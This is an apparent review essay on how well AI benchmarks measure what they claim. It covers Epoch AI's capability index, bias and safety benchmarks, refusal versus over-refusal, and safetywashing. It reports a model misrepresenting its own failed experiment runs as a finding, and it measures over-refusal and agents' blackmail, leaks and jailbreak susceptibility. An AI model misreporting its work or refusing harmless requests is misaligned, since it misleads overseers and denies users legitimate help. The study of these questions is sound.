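The first component captured about half the variance, less than the 65 to 80% found in the larger studies of general factors. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, including games, computer-aided design and video as well as exam questions. The component's weights were all positive and fairly even, such as 0.30 for the GPQA Diamond science questions, 0.29 for the Aider programming test and 0.28 for a mock mathematics olympiad exam.

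Parallel analysis clearly supported the first component. The second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than random data would produce. These are the largest weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | do office tasks in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operate a computer | 0.35 |
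| Factorio Learning Environment | build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predict simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

The author first interpreted the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at mathematics. (Agentic tasks require a model to take many steps and use tools.) A colleague who saw the same results said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.

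There is little evidence that the component reflects mathematics in general. The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square is that benchmark's share of the component. The four agentic benchmarks make up 54%, the two vision benchmarks 20% and FrontierMath Tier 4 only 7%. If the component reflected mathematics in general, the mock olympiad exam and the easier FrontierMath problems should also have some of the largest weights, but they don't.

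The name "Claudiness" also describes only one end of the component. The five models at the other end were GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini, all from OpenAI. The component therefore contrasts two developers, and "OpenAI-ness" would fit equally well with the signs reversed. As on the leaderboards, related models make the sample look larger than it is. If each company makes similar choices from one release to the next, these ten models are closer to a single comparison than to ten independent observations.

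Newer models still show something like this contrast. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, scaled to match the general one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from an earlier calculation than the one in the table. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software. These models did not exist when Epoch AI found the component, so they are better evidence of a lasting difference between the developers than the borderline result is. However, the differences are only a few points, and software engineering did not have one of the largest weights in the original component.

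### Missing scores

Principal component analysis needs a complete score matrix, and Epoch AI's has many gaps. The researchers kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. They filled each gap with an average of scores from the five most similar models, weighted toward the closest matches.

Eight scores is a low minimum. If 30 benchmarks remained, a model with eight scores would have the other 22 estimated from other models.

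Filling gaps with the average score of similar models can make benchmarks look more closely related than they are. The earlier benchmarks A and B correlated 0.64 because the ability they share had a variance of 64 and each benchmark's own component had a variance of 36. If every score were replaced with the average of five equally able models' scores, the variance of each benchmark's own component would fall from 36 to 7.2, and the correlation would rise to 64 / 71.2, or 0.90. The effect in the real matrix must be smaller, because many scores were measured and the similar models are not exactly equal in ability. Poorly matched models could also lower correlations. Either way, the "about half" figure for the first component depends partly on how the gaps were filled.

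The second component is more vulnerable to this problem. Suppose only two of five Claude models were tested on The Agent Company, and both did unusually well. If all five have similar scores on other benchmarks, those two will probably be among the nearest neighbours of the other three, which will then get high estimates too. The matrix would appear to contain five Claude models that are good at office tasks, even though only two were tested on them.

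Parallel analysis protects against this only if the random data have the same gaps, filled in the same way. Epoch AI says only that its random data have the same shape as the real data. If those data had no gaps, they lacked the patterns that filling gaps creates. The threshold was then too low, which could decide whether a borderline component counts as more than noise.

The gaps are not random either, because developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, each with a chance error of 6 points, and publishes the five on which its model scored highest relative to its true ability. The published scores will be about 4.4 points too high on average. If one company tends to publish agentic results and another mathematics results, selective reporting could also exaggerate a contrast like the one between Claude and OpenAI's models.

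To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. It acknowledges that developers can also tune models for particular benchmarks, and suspects that developers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download) do so more aggressively. The component analysis is also biased toward models tested at more reasoning settings, because it uses each model's best score across settings. If four settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about one standard deviation too high on average.

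The index is less affected by gaps than the component analysis, because Epoch AI can fit the logistic curves to whatever scores exist. The index now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for each benchmark's scale. Fitting curves could also test the second component without filling any gaps. Researchers could give each model two capabilities instead of one, fit the curves to some of the scores, and check whether the second capability improves predictions of the rest. To check that the second capability doesn't just reflect who developed the model, they could leave out one developer's models at a time.

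### One ability, or many that developers improve together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and when they succeed, their models improve at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of that work, and the scores rise together. (The deep explanation is close to Spearman's common cause, while in the contingent one the common cause is the developer's effort and budget.)

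Past AI systems provide examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised systems on many language tasks at once.

Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, and without similar investment in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. This counts against the strictest deep view, in which developers can improve only one thing, but it is compatible with a milder version, in which a strong general ability accounts for most of a model's performance and specialised training adds a little. The first component explains about half the variance and the second is barely distinguishable from noise, which fits the milder version at least as well as it fits the contingent world.

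Epoch AI considers spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Developers are buying practice environments for particular industries, which seems wasteful if general ability would improve the skills those industries need anyway. Even this evidence is not decisive, because practice in one industry might also help in others.

The two views imply different results on a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. In the deep world, models with higher index values should do better on it, as they do on familiar benchmarks. In the contingent world, the index should predict little about scores on it, and a 2026 model might do no better than one from 2024. A positive but clearly weaker correlation than usual would suggest a mixture of the two.

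Such a benchmark is hard to find. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual tests towards the contingent view.

Two later results come close to this test. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted neuropsychological tests, which are not obvious training targets, yet these ranked ten models much as standard benchmarks did. That favours the deep view, but ten models is a small sample, and developers may well have trained on abstract puzzles similar to Raven's matrices.

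The other result comes from Epoch AI's tests of models on *Slay the Spire*, a card-based video game nearly a decade old, and its 2026 sequel, which the models knew much less about. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The top models were therefore not relying only on memorised knowledge of the original. But the two games are similar, so a model could do well at both through practice on strategy games, without the broad ability that the deep view requires. Testing that view would also require relating the sequel's results to the index across many models.

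### Does the index predict real work?

Epoch AI has some evidence of the index's criterion validity from another measure of capability. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. But the time horizon is also based on test tasks, and comparing the index with performance on work that an employer needs done would be a more demanding check.

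In October 2026, Epoch AI ran such a check on its own work by giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

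In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave each task a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and scored models by the percentage they met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work had it come from an employee.

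A report can meet most of its requirements and still be useless because of one mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

Hong then tested six newer models and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index.

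A 17-point gap on Epoch AI's tasks between two models with the same index value is compatible with the index having quite high criterion validity. Suppose that, across many models, task scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and correlate 0.9 with the index. The part of the task score that the index doesn't predict then has a standard deviation of 25 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 11 points. The difference in task scores between two models with the same index value has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so more than a quarter of such pairs would differ by 17 points or more.

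The gap is also uncertain. If there are 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95% interval for a 17-point gap runs from about 4 to 30 points. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the interval includes zero. The tasks also come from a single employer, which wrote the requirements and judged the results.

No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI removes tasks once a model can do them, models will always seem to fall short on the tasks that remain.

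In October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on the work tasks. So in both rounds the Claude model did better at Epoch AI's work than its index value would suggest. The second component may plausibly explain this, because the work consists of agentic tasks, and the older Claude models also did better on those than their general capability predicted. Two pairs of models from the same two companies are weak evidence for this explanation. If it is right, though, an employer choosing between models with similar index values would learn more from their agentic task scores than from small differences in the index.

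Another test of professional work ranked the two November models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Which model does better depends on the job, so real work is not a single criterion either. To measure the criterion validity of the index, researchers would need to give several such sets of tasks to many models from different developers, with a wide range of index values.

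## A direct test with 56 benchmarks and 53 models

In the factor analyses, researchers grouped benchmarks by how their scores correlated and named the groups afterwards. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead groups benchmarks by what their makers say they measure, then tests these groups for convergent and discriminant validity.

### Labels, exclusions and models

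For each benchmark, the researchers took a short phrase from the paper that introduced it. They used HELM's category for benchmarks HELM had already classified and grouped the rest by similarity. For example, they grouped a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" with a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". This produced four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour).

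They then dropped eight of the 56 benchmarks. On four, the scores of the best and median models differed by no more than 5% of the possible range, too little for a ranking to mean much. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, apparently because of how the models formatted their answers. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Two random rankings of three models agree one time in six, so a few benchmarks with similar faults may have passed the comparison with HELM. Of the 48 that remained, 17 have capability labels and 31 have safety labels.

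The 53 models are all instruction-tuned and come from 31 families. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families to get confidence intervals for the correlations. But Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 count as separate families, and the 31 families come from only 15 developers, so the intervals may still be too narrow.

### One shared ability or two

The main measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the models' rankings on two benchmarks and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Desai and colleagues also analysed individual questions on the 37 benchmarks where each answer is marked right or wrong. They used the simplest IRT formula, in which questions differ only in difficulty.

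For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula to 80% of the answers twice, once giving each language model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the other 20%, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a fitted formula rates a right answer above a wrong one. Suppose one language model is strong on benchmark A and weak on B, and another is the reverse. A single ability makes both look mediocre and gives poor predictions, so using separate abilities might raise the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86, a difference of 0.06. A difference near zero means that one ability predicts the answers about as well as two.

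| Pairs of benchmarks | Average AUC difference |
| --- | --- |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

The published intervals for most of these figures are only about 0.002 either way. But they come from resampling questions, so they don't measure how much the figures would change with a different set of models.

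### Reasoning and knowledge

Except for summarisation, benchmarks with the same capability label correlated no more strongly on average than benchmarks with different labels. With summarisation excluded, the average correlation within a label minus the average across labels was 0.00 for all 53 models, −0.01 for the 27 released before October 2024, and 0.00 for the 26 released later.

The item-level figures are less symmetrical. Separate abilities are needed less for two knowledge benchmarks (0.002) than for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark (0.011), as we would expect if knowledge were a distinct construct. But they are needed more for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016) than for the mixed pair. So the knowledge tests resemble one another, while the reasoning tests differ from each other at least as much as they differ from knowledge tests.

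That is easier to understand given that the eight benchmarks labeled "reasoning" include school mathematics, law school admission questions, HellaSwag's everyday scenes, and a test of whether two database records describe the same thing. Narrower labels might do better. Epoch AI sorted its own benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so the difference is uncertain. The results from the 53 models are evidence against a separate "reasoning" ability as benchmark makers currently use the word, but they don't rule out a narrower one, such as mathematical reasoning.

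The test conditions may also have hidden a difference. Models got only five tokens for a multiple-choice answer, and only one of the eight reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K, had a prompt that asked models to show their working. A few models in the sample, such as OpenAI's o1, reason before answering even without being asked, but most don't.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, provide evidence that this matters. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal state just before the model answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's accuracy on SciQ, a test of science facts, was 69 percentage points higher than always choosing the most common answer would give. The gain was only 18 points on a logic test and 11 on a mathematics test. For two other models, the classifier did barely better than that baseline on the logic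 and mathematics tests. The classifier may miss information that the model can use, but the result suggests that models often don't have the answer to a reasoning question until they have worked it out.

They also tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks with and without a prompt to think step by step. The prompt raised the average reasoning score of 14 models but the average knowledge score of only nine, which is about how many would improve by chance if the prompt had no effect on knowledge. An experiment like this can separate two kinds of task even when correlations can't, because the models' ranking stays the same if they all gain equally. But if some models gained much more than others, tests that let models write out their reasoning might show a reasoning factor that doesn't appear with five-token answers.

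### What removing the general factor could change

Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing labels, a limitation they acknowledge. The sample mixes tiny models with very large ones, so most capability benchmarks will correlate with each other regardless of what they measure.

If every test had the same loading on the general factor, removing that factor wouldn't provide evidence of a separate reasoning ability, because equal correlations within and across labels would leave nothing for a reasoning factor to explain. But the loadings probably differ, partly because some tests are noisier. The MATH sample had only 30 questions, so a model that can solve half of such problems would typically score about 9 points too high or too low by luck. With 1,000 questions, the typical error would be 1.6 points.

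Suppose the eight reasoning tests have loadings of 0.7 on the general factor and the five knowledge tests have loadings of 0.9. The general factor alone then predicts a correlation of 0.49 between two reasoning tests, 0.63 between a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and 0.81 between two knowledge tests. Now suppose the reasoning tests actually correlate at 0.57 and the other correlations are as predicted. The average correlation over the 28 reasoning pairs and ten knowledge pairs is then 0.63, the same as between reasoning and knowledge tests, so the comparison used by Desai and colleagues would show no difference. Yet the correlation between reasoning tests is 0.08 higher than the general factor predicts. With the general factor removed, they would correlate at 0.08 / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.16, while reasoning and knowledge tests wouldn't correlate at all.

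These data could therefore contain a modest reasoning factor, but the published averages aren't enough to tell. The researchers suggest removing the first principal component from each benchmark's scores. Anyone who does this should compare the correlations for same-label pairs with those for different-label pairs rather than with zero, because removing a component pushes the remaining correlations below zero on average, as it did in Krakauer's data. Removing the component would also remove the effect of whatever reasoning nearly all the capability tests require.

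The leaderboard results of Hardy and colleagues suggest that a distinct knowledge factor is more likely to appear than a distinct reasoning factor. The MMLU-Pro factor rose with model size, but the BBH and GPQA factors hardly did. The MMLU-Pro slope was only moderately stable, with a reliability of 0.57, but two studies that didn't use factor analysis had similar results. Wang and colleagues found that knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores, and Yang (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found larger gains in knowledge than in reasoning across 15 models.

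For someone choosing a model today, the original finding holds either way. On average, a high score on one benchmark labelled reasoning predicts performance on other reasoning benchmarks no better than it predicts performance on knowledge benchmarks.

### Weak agreement among safety benchmarks

The average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower than the capability average. The gap was wider among the newer models (0.38) than the older ones (0.21). Many pairs of refusal, safety detection or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Safety detection has the least evidence, with only three benchmarks and therefore three correlations.

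The general factor probably doesn't explain the weak agreement, since it usually raises correlations. A more serious objection is that these concepts may have several parts that needn't go together, like the parts of the APGAR score. One bias benchmark rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context calls for it, while another, DecodingTrust-Fair, penalises differences between groups in a model's predictions. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without either benchmark being faulty. Desai and colleagues accept this, and don't treat low correlations as proof of poor construction.

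Still, weak agreement means that one bias score can't replace the others. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion after finding that widely used methods ranked the same models differently.

The item-level figure for safety benchmarks, 0.032, is harder to interpret because the IRT formula is so simple. It lacks the separate slope for each question and the minimum success rate for guessing that common extensions add, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes. If two benchmarks measured exactly the same ability, but questions on the second separated strong models from weak ones three times as sharply, no single set of abilities would fit both under the simple formula. The version with two abilities would then predict better even though the benchmarks measure only one.

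This problem exaggerates differences between benchmarks, so it may inflate the 0.032, but it can't explain why reasoning and knowledge look so alike. A shortage of questions could explain that. The researchers cut the larger benchmark in each pair to the size of the smaller, so any comparison with MATH used 30 questions from each, about 24 of them for fitting. Two abilities estimated from so few answers may predict no better than one, even when the abilities differ.

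*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) defends using a single ability for language models on the grounds that they are all first trained to predict internet text and that this training dominates their performance. The argument is plausible for exam questions but less convincing for refusal, which depends heavily on what developers do after that stage.

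### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks measure how often a model declines harmful requests. Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often it declines harmless requests that look harmful, such as a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. Desai and colleagues scored both so that higher is better, which means a model that answers harmless requests gets a high over-refusal score.

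The two sets of scores had an average correlation of −0.42, with an interval entirely below zero. When a different language model judged the answers to four of the datasets, the correlation was −0.48. The general factor can't produce this result, because if capable models did better on both kinds of test, the correlation would be positive.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had already found a stronger version of the same pattern. Across 32 models, the rates of refusing harmful and safe prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, which would be −0.89 on the scale Desai and colleagues use.

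A negative correlation shows that the two scores differ, but it doesn't show that they measure two unrelated things. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score and the worst possible over-refusal score. Suppose each model has a readiness to refuse, t, and a separate skill at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, d. Then, roughly,

refusal score = d + t

over-refusal score = d − t

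If readiness to refuse (t) and skill (d) are uncorrelated across models, the correlation between the scores is (variance of d − variance of t) / (variance of d + variance of t). A correlation of −0.42 then means that the variance of readiness to refuse is about 2.4 times the variance of skill. For a correlation of −0.89, the ratio is about 17.

The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. This might mean that newer models differ less in their overall readiness to refuse, but both samples are small. Cui and colleagues also found that newer models tended to refuse fewer safe prompts.

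The AUC difference of 0.062, the largest for any two concepts, partly reflects the direction of the scores. The shared-ability formula assumes that a model with more ability does better on both benchmarks, so it can't represent an inverse relation. Desai and colleagues therefore reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before pairing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't report doing this for refusal and over-refusal. If one of those sets were reversed, a single tendency to refuse might predict both fairly well. Developers would still need both scores, because a high refusal score alone doesn't show whether a model has good judgement or just refuses often.

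### Agreement that comes from the method

Desai and colleagues looked for method effects in two ways. First, they compared bias scores for gender and race. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, BBQ's gender score should correlate more strongly with DecodingTrust's gender score than with BBQ's race score. Instead, correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. This pattern resembles the schoolchildren's peer ratings in Campbell and Fiske's paper.

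Some of the 0.72 could be real, since a model that stereotypes women may also stereotype ethnic minorities. But experiments that vary the method support a method effect. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning had little effect on bias when models judged groups separately, but reinforced it when they had to compare groups. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the answer format often reversed the ranking of models, though the study tested only three models, all small.

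Second, the researchers tested whether score format or concept better predicts which of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks correlate. They compared three formats: multiple choice, free responses matched to a reference answer, and free responses graded by a language model. They used a partial Mantel test, which fits the correlations between pairs of benchmarks to whether each pair shares a format and whether it shares a concept, then shuffles the benchmarks many times to estimate how often chance would produce the same result. A shared format had a weight of 0.275 and a shared concept had a weight of 0.138, both statistically significant. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the weight for format rose to 0.526 and the weight for concept fell to −0.058.

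The second pair of figures depends on very little evidence, though it looks decisive. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does, so the benchmarks graded by a language model are almost the same set as the refusal benchmarks. The 20 benchmarks form 190 pairs, and the two explanations make different predictions for only 35 of them. Of those, 16 combine a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and the other 19 all involve the same refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench.

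That benchmark's pattern of correlations is consistent with a method effect. It correlates about 0.5 with two reasoning tests and clusters with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of the other refusal tests. But picking the safer of two options is a different task from refusing a request, so more than the format changed. The three-format comparison is better founded, because the reasoning benchmarks use two formats.

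A cleaner test is to ask the same questions in two formats. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with five models. Removing the answer options raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and 19.6 on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but lowered MMLU scores by 9.2. The scoring method changed along with the format, so these shifts are the combined effect of both changes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that replacing multiple choice with free responses also changed the rankings of leading models.

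### The relabelling test

The last analysis checks whether an individual benchmark has the right label. The statistic is

average |ρ| with benchmarks of the proposed label − average |ρ| with benchmarks of the current label

where |ρ| is the size of a rank correlation, ignoring its sign. If a bias benchmark had an average of 0.50 with reasoning tests and 0.35 with other bias tests, the result would be 0.15, in favour of relabelling it as reasoning.

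BBQ's accuracy score had exactly that difference, 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The options are John, Maria and the correct answer, "not answerable". A model that chooses John may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also have failed to notice that the text doesn't contain the answer.

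The researchers took this hypothesis from the factor analysis of HELM, where BBQ loaded on the reasoning factor, and tested it on a different set of scores. The result also held among both older and newer models. It shows that BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning benchmark than like the other bias benchmarks. It doesn't show that reasoning is a better label than knowledge, because the two can't be separated in these data and the researchers report no comparison with knowledge for BBQ. Format may also contribute, since BBQ accuracy is the share of right answers, as in the reasoning tests, while several of the other bias benchmarks measure gaps between groups. Removing the general factor could therefore shrink the 0.15 considerably.

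DecodingTrust-Fair had a similar result, 0.14 towards knowledge, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender. The score is based on the gap between groups, and a larger gap is worse. If a model predicts a high income for 40% of the men and 25% of the women, the gap is 15 percentage points. A model that knows more about how unequal incomes have been may produce a larger gap and therefore score worse.

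"Knowledge" would be a misleading new label for this benchmark, since models with more knowledge tend to do worse on it. The statistic ignores signs, so a strong negative correlation counts as similarity. The evidence is also weaker than for BBQ, because the researchers chose this hypothesis after seeing the strong correlation in the same data, and finding the correlation again in the older and newer halves of that sample doesn't fix the problem.

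To check that the method doesn't relabel everything, it was applied to OR-Bench's over-refusal score. All three capability labels fitted much worse than the current label, with results between −0.62 and −0.52.

The BBQ result matters most in practice. Desai and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark in their releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without other evidence, a new model's better BBQ score may reflect greater capability rather than less bias.

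## Whether safety benchmarks measure more than general capability

BBQ may not be the only safety benchmark that tracks capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to check this systematically, in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. A developer could do this, even unintentionally, by training a larger model and reporting its higher scores on safety benchmarks.

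### A capability score and what correlates with it

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on 12 standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They put the scores on a common scale and took the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, orienting all safety scores so that higher is safer.

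| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | conversation, graded for what people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear context | questions that the text answers | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 0.29 |
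| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | questions that the text doesn't answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's own view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks correlated between 0.62 and 0.90 with the capability score. ETHICS correlated more strongly with that score than four of the benchmarks used to compute it did. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capability.

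The sign of a benchmark's correlation with capability matters for safetywashing but not for construct validity. Larger models usually score worse on WMDP, so nobody can use that score to pass off capability as safety. But its correlation with capability is −0.88, which means it ranks models almost as a capability test would, in reverse. This is expected, because WMDP consists of knowledge questions and a model scores well by getting them wrong.

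The scoring formula can also make a safety score depend on capability. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while an overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always 100% confident gets a better score of 0.10. When both measures were flipped so that higher is better, the Brier score on MMLU correlated 0.96 with accuracy across the chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only 0.20.

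### When capability itself reduces harm

Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capability, its scores will rise anyway as developers build more capable models. They therefore recommend that safety researchers work on problems that will persist or get worse as models improve, and that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

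This argument is about where to spend effort, and it doesn't show that a highly correlated test is useless. Greater capability can reduce harm. A model that knows more pharmacology will recommend fewer dangerous doses, which benefits patients even if nobody calls the improvement safety research. Ren and colleagues accept that a safety property tied to capability will probably improve in stronger models, but add that overall risk may still rise because those models also have more knowledge useful for building weapons. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their forum post about the paper, they exempt "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold of capability.

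A correlation of 0.82 therefore has two possible explanations. Capability may produce the safety property, or the test may measure capability instead of the property. For machine ethics, the published figures give some support to the second. Besides ETHICS, Ren and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful choices in text adventure games. It correlated −0.50 with capability. If one test correlates 0.82 with capability and another −0.50, the correlation between the two can't be higher than

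0.82 × (−0.50) + √((1 − 0.82²) × (1 − 0.50²)) ≈ 0.09

Models that were better at recognising moral considerations can't have behaved noticeably better in the games. At least one of the two tests is therefore a poor measure of what "machine ethics" is meant to describe.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark graded by coin tosses would be uncorrelated with capability. The size of the difference in scores also matters. If the strongest model scores only two points higher than the weakest, the correlation may be 0.9, but training a larger model will barely raise its safety score.

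### How the correlation depends on the models

One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that the correlations reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and could change with other models or new safety techniques, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that persist with scale.

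The paper's results differ considerably between base and chat models. Refusal of direct harmful requests on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts, correlated −0.66 with capability among 27 base models but only −0.18 among the chat models. The HarmBench correlations probably differ because base models haven't been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones are better at doing what the prompt asks. For the ambiguous half of BBQ, the correlation was 0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models.

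The 26 chat models also came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen1.5. Even if all 26 were independent, the correlation of −0.31 for human jailbreaks would be compatible with a true value from about −0.63 to 0.10. The high correlations are much more certain, at least for models of that period.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests of AI agents, measuring capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores. Among 21 models, capability correlated −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With roughly twice as many models, the correlations were −0.16 and 0.34. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the relation may not have changed, but neither sample establishes how strong it is. Among models with similar capability,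 safety still differed considerably by developer.

Small samples can also suggest trade-offs that don't exist. Across seven models, the same researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour in records of agents' actions and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

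The choice of metric also mattered. The records came from the R-Judge benchmark, on which models label each record safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also flawed because a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 tested models.

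*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating in human preference votes. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten models in ten languages, higher MMLU accuracy was associated with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). Subtracting each model's and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03, but it also removed the differences between models, so the −0.03 isn't evidence about whether more capable models are safer.

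### Three factors behind eight safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark can be distinct from capability without measuring a single trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used IRT to estimate a single ability for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

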